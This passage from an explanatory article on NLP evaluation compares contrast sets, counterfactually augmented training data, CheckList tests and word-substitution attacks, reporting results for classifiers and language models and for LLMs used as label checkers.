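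Builders can also tag each edit with the phenomenon it targets, which shows where a model fails. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model had an F1 score of 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on those with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. The added steps are the easiest to criticize for making the task harder, but the model did best on them. Small differences between tags are less reliable. On MATRES, accuracy was 66.5% for edits that changed the order of events in the text and 60.0% for edits to words such as "once", but only about 96 edits were of the second kind, so the gap could easily be chance.

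### Why experts write them without a model

Gardner and colleagues prefer a dataset's authors to crowd workers because the authors know what the dataset should test and can judge whether an edited example still belongs to the same task, which is hard to explain in short instructions. The extra work is small compared with making the dataset.

They also advise against using a program to generate the edits. Rules for replacing words can produce edits that keep the label, but a program that can reliably change the label and give the correct new one must usually be able to do the task already. They gave this advice in 2020, before language models made such edits much easier to produce.

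The people writing the edits should not look at a model's answers. If they did, they would tend to choose edits that fool that model, and the set would reflect its particular weaknesses instead of the true boundary. A second model with different weaknesses might then score well without being any better. Attacks have this problem by design, because they keep only the edits that fooled a model. Gardner and colleagues accept one exception, where writers try a few early edits on a baseline model to decide which phenomena are worth the effort.

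This rule does not make the sets fully independent of existing models. All ten datasets were already public, as were models trained on them, and the editors were specialists who may well have known where those models failed. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets made after a dataset's release can be biased in this way, and they recommend releasing the two together, before anyone has built models for the dataset.

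### The 2020 results

Gardner and colleagues tested one model per dataset, each at or near the best available at the time. In the table, the number of edited examples excludes the pivots. Scores are percentages, except the F1 scores for DROP and Quoref.

| Dataset | Task | Sets | Edited examples | Original test | Edited examples only | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photos true? | 479 | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
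| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 239 | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading questions with counting or arithmetic | 623 | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
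| Quoref | Reading questions about who or what a word refers to | 415 | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a background passage to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 70 | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Is an answer about time plausible? | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited examples. These drops can't be used to rank the tasks, because the models, measures and kinds of edit differ between tasks. For tasks with free-form answers, measuring consistency requires a threshold for counting an answer as correct. On DROP, a set counts as consistent if every answer in it has an F1 above 0.8.

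The edited examples might be harder or more ambiguous than the originals. To check this, members of the team answered at least 100 original examples from each of four datasets, along with one edited version of each example. No one answered examples they had edited.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Fall for people | Fall for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
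| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

For IMDb, this is good evidence that the edited reviews have clear labels. Gardner and colleagues call human performance comparable on all four datasets, but this is slightly overstated for Quoref, where people's scores fell by nearly half as much as the model's. The check also left out DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, where model scores fell the most. The people tested were researchers in the field, who may read more carefully than most.

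### What a consistency score means

Consistency is never higher than accuracy on the same examples, and it tends to fall as the sets get larger. If a model gets 90% of items right and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four items in a set right 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 66% of the time. Its mistakes may not be independent, however. They could fall in as many different sets as possible, which gives the lowest consistency, or fill up a few sets completely, which gives the highest. For a model with 90% accuracy overall, the possibilities are:

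| Items in each set, including the pivot | Lowest possible consistency | With independent mistakes | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 6 | 40% | 53% | 90% |

Consistency scores for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. The score is 59.0% for BoolQ and 77.8% for IMDb, but a BoolQ set has nearly six items on average and an IMDb set has two. If every BoolQ set were of average size and the model's mistakes were independent, consistency on BoolQ would be only about 17%. The mistakes were evidently concentrated in certain sets, perhaps because all the questions in a set are about the same paragraph.

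*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* proposes *relative consistency* to account for the dependence of consistency on accuracy. This measure compares a model's consistency score with the distribution of scores achievable at the same accuracy. It lets researchers ask whether a model's higher consistency reflects more than higher accuracy.

Pairs with two opposite labels allow a more exact reading. A model that gives both members the same answer gets exactly one right, and a model that changes its answer gets either both right or both wrong. Let a be the accuracy on the pivots, b the accuracy on the edited versions and c the consistency. The share of pairs with two wrong answers is then

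w = 1 − a − b + c

because adding the two error rates, 1 − a and 1 − b, counts those pairs twice.

For IMDb, the error rate is 6.2% on the original reviews and 15.8% on the contrast reviews. Consistency is lowest when no pair has two wrong answers, which here would give 100 − 6.2 − 15.8 = 78.0%. The reported figure is 77.8%, and rounding can't explain the difference. Either the three figures don't all come from the same pairs, or one of them contains a small error. Gardner and colleagues don't say which original reviews the 93.8% accuracy refers to.

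This probably makes little difference to the conclusion. Gardner and colleagues reused the test reviews, training data and BERT set-up of Kaushik and colleagues, who measured 93.2% accuracy on the 488 originals. With that figure, BERT would have been wrong about both reviews in 0.4% of pairs, so it gave the same answer to both reviews in nearly all the failed pairs. In most of these, about 15% of all pairs, it was right about the original and missed the change of verdict, which is over-invariance. In most of the rest, it was wrong about the original and the edit made its answer correct. At this level of accuracy, even independent mistakes would put two wrong answers in only about 1% of pairs, so the IMDb result shows what kind of mistake BERT made, but not that BERT was unusually reluctant to change its answer.

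The parser's accuracies on the original and edited sentences come from the same 150 pairs, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of sentences. The parser got 97 originals and 69 edited versions right, but it got both right in only 26 pairs. It got exactly one right in 114 pairs and neither in 10. Independent mistakes at the same accuracies would have left about 45 pairs fully correct, and tossing a coin for each sentence would have left about 37. Since there are normally only two reasonable attachments, the parser must have chosen the same one for both sentences in most of the 114 pairs.

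According to Gardner and colleagues, the parser mostly chose between two words, such as "demanded" and "talks", by how strongly each is tied to "with", and made little use of what came after. The same type of parser had scored 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, where these ambiguous phrases are a small part of the total. The chosen sentences were hard even before the edits. The parser got 64.7% of their attachments right, compared with 79.0% for prepositions in general.

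*Competency Problems* offers some support for this explanation. It counted how often each verb-preposition combination went with each attachment in one of the four collections that supplied the parser's training data. Many of the combinations that also appear in the contrast set leaned towards one attachment by more than chance would explain, or nearly did. A strong leaning can reflect real usage, though. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have". The paper says only that such patterns could explain the low consistency, and it did not retrain the parser without them.

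### Counterfactually augmented data

The rewritten reviews and inference pairs by Kaushik and colleagues closely resemble contrast sets, but crowd workers wrote them, and they were mainly for training. A *counterfactual* review is the original review as it might have read with a different verdict, and *counterfactually augmented data* is a training set that contains both versions.

Two workers rewrote each review. Each rewrite took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers read all the rewrites and rejected about 2%, mostly because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam. For inference pairs, they paid other workers to check the labels and discarded about 9% of the data.

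To reverse a review's verdict, some workers changed the adjectives, some put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, and some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues compared the places where two workers had edited the same review and found an average overlap of 25.5%, where 100% would mean that both had edited exactly the same words. For reviews of up to 50 words, the overlap was 41.6%. A single rewrite is therefore a very small sample of the ways a review's verdict could be reversed.

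Gardner and colleagues edited the same 488 test reviews as the crowd workers, which allows a rough comparison of expert and crowd edits. BERT, trained on 19,000 original reviews, scored 88.3% on the crowd's versions and 84.2% on the experts'. The experts' edits seem to have been somewhat harder, although the two figures come from separate experiments and the difference is only about 20 reviews.

Adding the rewrites to the training data made BERT much better at classifying rewrites:

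| BERT's training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on crowd rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 rewrites | 93.2% | 93.9% |

With the total held at 3,400 reviews, the mixture lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the originals and raised it by 9.0 points on the rewrites. It also raised BERT's accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

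The gain on rewrites is difficult to interpret because rewrites have distinctive patterns. A linear model trained only on rewrites scored 91.2% on other rewrites and 58.3% on original reviews. BERT could also learn to distinguish rewrites from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on one batch of rewrites may have partly learned how crowd workers reverse a verdict, so another batch from the same workers is not a fully independent test.

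Results on inference were less encouraging. Training on a mixture of 8,300 original and rewritten SNLI pairs raised BERT's accuracy on rewrites from 55.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested models on inference data from other sources. Adding rewrites helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples, and it sometimes made models less robust to specially written challenge examples. Since a rewrite takes a worker about as long as a new example, the paper reports no obvious value in paying for rewrites as training data under the methods then in use. It argues that expert edits are still useful for testing.

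The likely reason is that workers' edits are not varied enough. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) kept the training set at 700 SNLI originals and 700 rewrites and changed only how many kinds of edit the rewrites contained. Models trained on more kinds of edit did better on MultiNLI. The SNLI rewrites were more useful than ordinary data below about 2,000 examples but less useful above that, because new ordinary examples kept adding variety while new rewrites mostly repeated the same kinds of edit.

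### CheckList

CheckList covers both kinds of edit in one framework. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The tester makes a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, names or misspellings, and a column for each of three types of test.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor." In an *invariance test*, the tester makes an edit that preserves the label and checks that the model's answer stays the same. Like an attack, this test can reveal over-sensitivity, but the tester makes the same kind of edit to every text instead of searching for one that fools the model. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes an edit that should move the answer in a known way. For example, the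 tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline and checks that the predicted sentiment does not become more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare the model's predictions before and after the edit. This makes some directional tests weaker than a contrast set. A classifier whose predictions were unaffected by "You are lame." would pass, since its prediction would not become more positive. The same classifier would fail a contrast set in which the edit reversed the label. A directional test avoids this weakness if it specifies the new label, as in the tests for duplicate questions. For example, if two duplicate questions are about the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, the correct label becomes "not duplicate".

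Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa. Changing a place name in a tweet should not affect its sentiment, but it changed Google's prediction 20.8% of the time and RoBERTa's 6.4%. Adding a negative phrase made Google's score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three services failed at least 90% of the time, BERT 84.8% and RoBERTa 7.2%. These results are for systems from 2019 and 2020.

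Two of the tests for duplicate questions make nearly the same edit but have opposite correct outcomes. Changing a person's name in both questions should not change the model's answer, but BERT failed this test 11.8% of the time and RoBERTa 9.4%. Changing the name in only one question should make the pair non-duplicates, and here the failure rates were 35.1% for BERT and 30.1% for RoBERTa. For this kind of edit, both models missed a real difference about three times as often as they changed their answer over an irrelevant one. The comparison is approximate, because a failure on the first test also required the model's probability to shift by more than 0.1.

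CheckList also makes large test sets easier to write. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces hundreds of sentences from a few short word lists, and a masked language model can suggest words for the lists. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in the field two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions, using only minimum functionality tests. Those who worked unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests with about 7 examples each, and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who had the list of abilities and the templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests with about 198 examples each, and found 6.2 such bugs.

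Templates produce short, artificial sentences, whereas the edits in a contrast set start from the texts of the original dataset. BERT and RoBERTa failed many simple negation tests built from templates, but were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on the ordinary validation sentences that contained a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the ordinary score was misleading, because a sentence can contain "not" without its label depending on that word. Someone who cares mainly about typical reviews could reply that the templates exaggerate how often the weakness matters. A contrast set made from those validation sentences would help to resolve this disagreement.

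### Why a pass proves little

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". If the label is right, a wrong answer shows that the model's boundary differs from the true one near that pivot, but a full set of right answers does not show that they match, because the set omits most of the texts near the pivot. If a model were wrong about 5% of those texts, a random sample of five would miss the problem 77% of the time.

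Using many pivots helps only in part, because experts do not choose their edits at random. With hundreds of sets, a 5% error rate would show up in the total, but a weakness that none of the edits tests would not. Gardner and colleagues suggested in 2020 that existing models already handled the phenomena in IMDb and PERSPECTRUM relatively well, since consistency on both was close to 80%. That conclusion is reasonable for the kinds of edit in those two sets, but the scores don't measure performance on other kinds.

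CheckList has the same limit. All three commercial services passed a fairness test by labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

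## Later contrast-set results and sets made with language models

The 2020 consistency scores come from models such as BERT and RoBERTa. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with Flan-T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to follow written instructions.

### Flan-T5 on the original sets

For each task, Gupta and colleagues gave Flan-T5 an instruction and eight worked examples. The model's earlier training had included the training data of every dataset in the experiment except CondaQA, a separate dataset of contrasting questions about negation. The researchers left out NLVR2, which requires photos, and the parsing set, on which prompting did not give reasonable results.

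On every set, Flan-T5's score on the original examples was much higher than its consistency. Some gap is unavoidable, because consistency also requires right answers to the edited examples. Compared with the 2020 results, consistency rose a lot on IMDb, ROPES, Quoref and MC-TACO, but it was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, performance on the ordinary task improved but consistency did not.

The BoolQ result is less certain than the DROP result because there are only 70 BoolQ sets. A BoolQ score near the 2020 figure of 59.0% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the 623 DROP sets.

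Gupta and colleagues also tried two techniques that often improve a model's reasoning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples include explanations, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This did not raise consistency on any dataset. In self-consistency, the model reasons through the same question several times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. Self-consistency helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. These results may not apply to later models trained specifically to reason at length.

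Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Tülu-2, were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average. Tülu-2, which is Llama-2 with further training, beat Flan-T5 only on PERSPECTRUM. On BoolQ and ROPES, it came close to Flan-T5's ordinary score but was less consistent.

The accuracy of models trained on a single task shows the same split between IMDb and the other datasets. The table gives the best result on each set of edited examples among models that scored at least 85% on their ordinary test.

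| Edited examples | Best accuracy | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set, by experts | 95.7% | 0.3 |
| IMDb rewrites, by crowd workers | 94.5% | 2.1 |
| SNLI rewrites, by crowd workers | 82.9% | 9.2 |
| BoolQ contrast set, by experts | 79.3% | 9.9 |
| BoolQ, a separate collection of edits | 78.1% | 11.1 |

The 95.7% on the experts' IMDb edits is well above BERT's 84.2% and slightly above the 93.9% that members of Gardner's team scored on a sample of them, so there is little room left for improvement on those reviews. The best BoolQ model also beat the 2020 model, which scored 71.1% on the edited questions, but its accuracy still dropped by almost ten points on them.

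CheckList, the grid of simple tests for separate abilities, exposed weaknesses in larger models too. Gupta and colleagues trained 19 models on duplicate questions, and all of them scored above 89% on the ordinary test. But each model scored at least 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 CheckList tests, and on seven tests no model scored above 60%. Although larger models generally did better, accuracy on some tests fell by 10% from one model size to the next.

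### Models from 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published consistency scores for 2025 or 2026 models on the original contrast sets. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. New scores would be harder to interpret, because the sets have been public since 2020 and a newer model's training data may include the edited examples and their labels.

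Recent papers do report "consistency", but often for label-preserving edits. *SCORE* (2025), which tested open models with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, measures how often a model's answers to the same question agree with each other. For a question with n answers,

consistency rate = (number of pairs of answers that match) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

If a model answers A four times and B once, 6 of the 10 pairs of answers match, so the rate is 60% whether the right answer is A, B or neither. A model that never changed its answer would score 100%, but its contrast consistency would be zero on pairs with label-changing edits.

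*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' answers to paraphrased versions of benchmark questions and shows that a model can be consistent but inaccurate. More accurate models tended to be less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more consistent among those with 16 billion to 150 billion (0.79). A weak model can be consistent by giving the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

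### A contrast set made of synonyms

Sanwal (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, uses the term "contrast set" for edits meant to keep the label. The experiment tested ELECTRA-small, a small relative of BERT, rather than a large language model. A program replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with random synonyms from WordNet. It left nouns alone because changing them was more likely to change the meaning. Sanwal then corrected the grammar by hand. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell from 89.9% on the original pairs to 72.5% on the edited ones.

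If the labels are right, this fall measures over-sensitivity. The test is close to a word-substitution attack that picks synonyms at random instead of searching for damaging ones. The 72.5% can't be compared with the 82.9% that Gupta's best model scored on the SNLI rewrites, because those rewrites were meant to change the label.

The name is technically correct, because the definition by Gardner and colleagues allows edits that preserve the label. But they also write that finding the boundary requires edits that change the label.

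Some of the synonyms may have changed the label anyway. One premise describes a woman painting stars on a picture of the American flag. The original hypothesis, that she is sewing, contradicts the premise. The edited hypothesis, that she is a tailor, could easily be true of a woman who is painting. ELECTRA-small predicted "neutral", and the test counted this as a mistake.

Two other examples have a subtler problem. In one, the premise describes a man talking on a phone, and "talks" in the hypothesis becomes "babbles". In the other, a woman's "plaid" shirt becomes "tartan". Sanwal keeps the label "entailment" in both cases. But not all talk is babble, and tartan is only one kind of plaid, so the new hypotheses don't strictly follow from the premises. Many readers would still accept "entailment", especially for the tartan shirt, but "neutral" is also defensible. The 17-point fall probably overstates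 how over-sensitive the model was.

After further training on similar edits, ELECTRA-small scored 85.5% on the set according to the abstract and 87.5% according to the introduction. Part of that gain could come from the model learning the procedure's labels, including the doubtful ones.

### Generating label-changing edits

Writing label-changing edits by hand takes minutes per example, so researchers have tried to automate the work. A program proposes edits, a person or program labels each one, and a filter removes the bad ones.

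Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) introduced a general-purpose generator of this kind in *Polyjuice*. They further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of sentences from several datasets in which one sentence is an edited version of the other. The user supplies a sentence and can choose a type of edit and mark where the change should go. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including adding a negation, changing a quantifier, replacing words, inserting or deleting a phrase and shuffling phrases.

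None of these types determines the new label. If the original sentence is "The acting is superb", a negation gives "The acting is not superb", which is probably negative. An insertion could give "The acting is superb throughout", which is still positive, or "The acting is superb for a school play", which is hard to label. *AutoCAD* (2022) also notes that Polyjuice does not aim for a particular label, so people still have to label what it produces. But they do not have to write the edits, and Wu and colleagues report about 70% less annotation effort than for edits written by hand.

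Polyjuice also depends on earlier human work, because it learned from existing pairs of original and edited sentences. *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that many classification tasks have no such pairs.

Polyjuice's output needs filtering before anyone considers labels. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), the researchers used it to generate 16 candidates for each text. Polyjuice chose where to edit for eight of them, and the researchers marked the place for the other eight. They filtered and ranked the candidates, kept the best one and tried up to five more times if none was valid. Some outputs still contained placeholder words, which the researchers had to delete.

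Other editors aim for a label directly. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), a survey, describes one called MiCE, which hides part of a text and has a language model fill in the gaps, given the remaining words and the opposite label. MiCE then keeps the versions that most confidently change a classifier's prediction. This is useful for explaining what the classifier responds to but unsuitable for testing whether it misses real changes, because MiCE discards every edit that leaves the prediction unchanged.

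Gardner and colleagues objected to automatic label-changing edits because a program able to make them can usually do the task already. This objection is weaker now than in 2020. A large language model can label edits for testing a much smaller classifier, since the two need not be equally good at the task. An editor that knows the original label and receives an instruction such as "make this review favourable" also has an easier task than a classifier that is given only the review.

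The objection still applies when the model under test is about as good as the model that supplies the labels. Suppose the labelling model has a 5% chance of mislabelling each edited example, independently of the others. A perfect classifier would then have a consistency of only 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 81% on sets with four edited examples each, because its right answers would count as mistakes wherever the label was wrong. A classifier that made the same mistakes as the labelling model would score higher than the perfect one.

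### Language models as label checkers

Someone building a contrast set could accept that some proposed labels will be wrong and use language models to find them. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one intended to be acceptable and the other not. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 crowd workers, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. At least half of a pair's judges rejected the intended label for 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs.

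Three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, checked every pair. In the forced-choice version, a model picked the more natural of the two sentences. In the rating version, it rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair failed if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. To compare the models with people fairly, Tang and Qu scored both against the judgments of other people. The table shows the results for English.

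| Checker | Agreement with the human majority | Share of rejected pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Models, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Models, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

A checker could match the high agreement figures for forced choice without reading the sentences. People supported the intended label for 329 of the 348 English pairs, so a program that approved every pair would agree with the majority 94.5% of the time and catch no bad labels. In one pair that the models approved, "James is pleasant to flee from" was meant to be acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" was not, but half of the crowd workers preferred the second sentence.

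These catch rates are rough because only 19 English pairs were rejected. A rate of 9–20% is about two to four pairs, while one person catches about nine. The models came much closer to people on the French pairs, where forced choice caught 38–46% of the rejected labels and one person caught 50%. Tang and Qu's main comparison, planned in advance, was between the best model checker and a panel of three people on the English pairs, using a score that combines catching bad labels with avoiding false alarms. The panel scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

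Rating the sentences separately caught more bad labels, but it also flagged 5.4–23.2% of the pairs that at least three-quarters of the people supported. When the model was shown the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree, it caught 28–40% of the bad labels on the English pairs, but one person still caught more.

The good pairs that the models flag tend to be harder for language models to get right. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, counting a pair as correct if the model gave the intended sentence the higher probability. Before this test, they had chosen Gemini's ratings as their main filter. Among pairs that people supported, the ten models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted, with English and French pairs combined.

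Removing the pairs the filter flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas removing the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. On the French set, the filter removed 426 pairs, but people rejected the labels of only 85 of them. It also kept 27 pairs whose labels people rejected. All ten models scored higher on the filter's version of the French set than on one filtered by people, by 3.4 points on average. On the English set, where the filter removed only 31 pairs, the models' average score was the same on both versions.

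People also object more often to hard pairs, which could explain some of the effect. Pairs that a single person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models than the rest, even when other people supported the label, compared with 19.5 points for pairs that the main filter flagged. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but their data can't confirm this. A Dutch experiment with the same filter found a gap of 13.4 points, although the difference from a single person's flags was less clear there. The filter barely changed the ranking of the ten models in English and French, so it mainly affects claims about how close models are to mastering the task.

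Applying these findings to contrast sets for classification is an inference, because Tang and Qu studied grammar. Native speakers often disagree about grammar, while a reversed film review usually has a much clearer label. Tang and Qu also tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters. A similar risk remains if a language model removes edits whose labels differ from its own. It may remove the correctly labelled edits that similar models get wrong, which are the most important ones in a contrast set.

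### Two judges on restaurant reviews

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tests simple classifiers that read a language model's internal states. The tests needed edits that change one attribute of a text and leave another alone. In a set of Amazon reviews, for example, the open model gpt-oss-120b added or removed negations without changing the opinion, as in replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". A program then checked that the negation had appeared or disappeared and that at most 35% of the words had changed.

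Two language models judged each edit that passed these checks. They received the two versions in random order, with no indication of which was the original or what was supposed to differ. An edit was kept only if both models approved its meaning and fluency. They approved 58% of the 1,427 negation edits.

Klein checked this procedure on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change the sentiment about the food or the service. Five other workers had labelled each version, so their labels could be used to judge whether the edit had worked. In 89 of the 529 pairs sampled, the majority label for the sentiment that the edit was meant to change had stayed the same.

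The two judges together rejected 84% of these failed edits, a far higher rate than that of the forced-choice checkers on English grammar. Of the edits they accepted, 94% were correct by the human labels, compared with 83% of the whole sample. But they rejected half of the correct edits. Some of those rejections were probably justified, because the judges also checked for awkward wording and other changes of meaning, which the human labels do not cover.

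Requiring approval from two judges partly explains both results. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, matched the human majority about 92% of the time on whether the sentiment had changed, roughly as often as a single worker did. The other, Qwen3-32B, matched it 77–84% of the time, and most of the mismatches were cases where it labeled the sentiment as changed and the workers did not.

Klein also planted known errors in edits that both judges had already accepted. On the Amazon reviews, both judges accepted 6–8% of the edits with reversed opinions and 16–18% of those with opinions made clearly stronger or weaker. They also accepted 70–88% of those with altered minor facts, as the rules allowed. Allowing such changes would be harmless for the verdict of a film review, but in natural language inference a minor fact can decide the label. Two other language models later read 100 of the accepted Amazon edits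 and rated 12–22% of the negation edits as wrong, so the judges had probably accepted a fair number of faulty edits.

The study did not measure whether the correct edits the judges rejected were especially hard for the models under test. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to people instead of deleting them, which avoids losing those edits. In the CEBaB sample, people would have checked about 295 rejected pairs instead of all 529. They would have recovered about 220 correct edits, but about 14 failed edits would have remained among the 234 pairs the judges accepted.

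## What each test measures and what it misses

An attack estimates a classifier's worst-case performance over many allowed edits, while a contrast set measures its performance on a small sample fixed in advance. Most of the differences in the table follow from this.

| | Adversarial attack | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Can a search find a label-preserving edit that makes the model wrong? | Does the model label a text and its expert-written variants correctly? |
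| Failure it usually finds | Over-sensitivity | Over-invariance |
| Choice of edits | A new search for each model | The same edits for every model |
| Comparing two models | Only with the same constraints, search and query limit | Direct, on the same sets |
| Main cost | Queries, plus label checks for each model | Expert time, once |
| Need for experts | Competent readers can check most edits | Specialists in the task write the edits |
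| Exposure to leakage | Originals can leak, but the edits are new | Originals and edits can both leak |
| Relevance where someone has a motive to cheat | High | Low |

Even with the same settings, an attack produces different edits for each model. People therefore have to check the labels separately for each model, because the edits may have reversed the true label more often for one than for the other.

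This repeated checking can make attacks more work than they seem. If five people each take half a minute to label each of 100 successful edits, the labeling takes about four hours per model, or 50 hours for twelve models. For most of their datasets, Gardner and colleagues could write 1,000 edits in that time, and anyone can reuse those edits on another model with almost no extra work.

Leakage into training data affects the two tests differently. A model trained on a contrast set can score well on it by memorising the answers. A model cannot memorise an attack's edits in advance, but it can memorise the original texts and their labels. Repeating a memorised label is correct for every label-preserving edit, so leaked originals can make a model look robust to attacks. Repeating it would be wrong for label-changing edits that have not leaked.

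### Four invented classifiers

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of film reviews. Each pair has an original and an edited version that gives the opposite verdict, and half of the originals are positive. The tester also runs a word-substitution attack on every review that a classifier labels correctly. The attack can replace ordinary words but not names, and the tester counts only substitutions that keep the true label.

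A classifier that always answers "positive" labels 100 of the 200 reviews correctly. No edit can change its answer, so the attack never succeeds. But it gets only one review right in each pair, so its contrast consistency is zero.

Another classifier correctly labels every review written in ordinary English but mislabels any review that contains a rare synonym, such as "photoplay" for "film". The 200 reviews contain no such words, so the classifier's consistency is 100%. If the attack can insert one into 180 of the reviews, the attack's success rate is 90%.

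A keyword-matching classifier labels a review negative if it contains a word from a list, such as "dull", and positive otherwise. In 60 of the 100 pairs, the edit swaps a listed word for praise, as in "The plot is dull" and "The plot is gripping", and the classifier labels both reviews correctly. In the other 40 pairs, the edit adds or removes "not", as in "The plot is gripping" and "The plot is not gripping". Neither version contains a listed word, so the classifier labels both positive and gets one wrong. It labels 160 of the 200 reviews correctly, but its consistency, the share of pairs with both reviews correct, is 60%.

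The attack fools the keyword matcher by replacing "dull" with "tedious", which is not on the list. This works on the 60 negative reviews that the matcher had labelled correctly. It does not work on the 100 positive ones, assuming no synonym for a word of praise is on the list. The attack's success rate is therefore 60 / 160 = 37.5%.

The successful attacks show that the keyword matcher's list is missing words such as "tedious". They don't show that the matcher ignores negation, because replacing words with synonyms never adds "not". The contrast set reveals that second fault but not the missing words.

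The last classifier has memorised the verdict for each film title. It labels all 100 original reviews correctly and all the edited ones incorrectly, because the edits change the verdict but keep the title.

| Classifier | Originals correct | Edited versions correct | Contrast consistency | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Breaks on rare synonyms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
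| Matches negative keywords | 80% | 80% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Recognises film titles | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the keyword matcher, the first two columns assume that half of the originals in the negation pairs are positive.

Neither test is sufficient, because a classifier can do perfectly on one and terribly on the other. Reporting ordinary accuracy next to the attack success rate would expose a classifier that always answers "positive". It would miss one that recognises titles, because that classifier labels every original correctly and withstands every attack without using the reviewer's opinion.

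### What a good score supports

A failed attack shows only that one search, with one set of allowed edits and one query limit, found nothing. The same search may succeed with a higher query limit, as TextFooler did on many short film reviews in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A tester could rule out a successful edit by trying every allowed one, but this is practical only for short texts with few possible replacements. Even a complete search of synonyms would not cover misspellings or paraphrases.

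A contrast set includes only the edits its writers thought of, so Gardner and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on how well a model's boundary matches the true one near the pivots. Adding an edit to a set can make a consistent model inconsistent, but it can't make an inconsistent model consistent. Likewise, extending an attack's search can add successes but cannot remove any. If the labels are right, both tests therefore tend to overestimate a model's robustness.

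Chance adds an error in either direction. If a tester measures a rate p on n randomly chosen texts, the usual 95% margin is approximately

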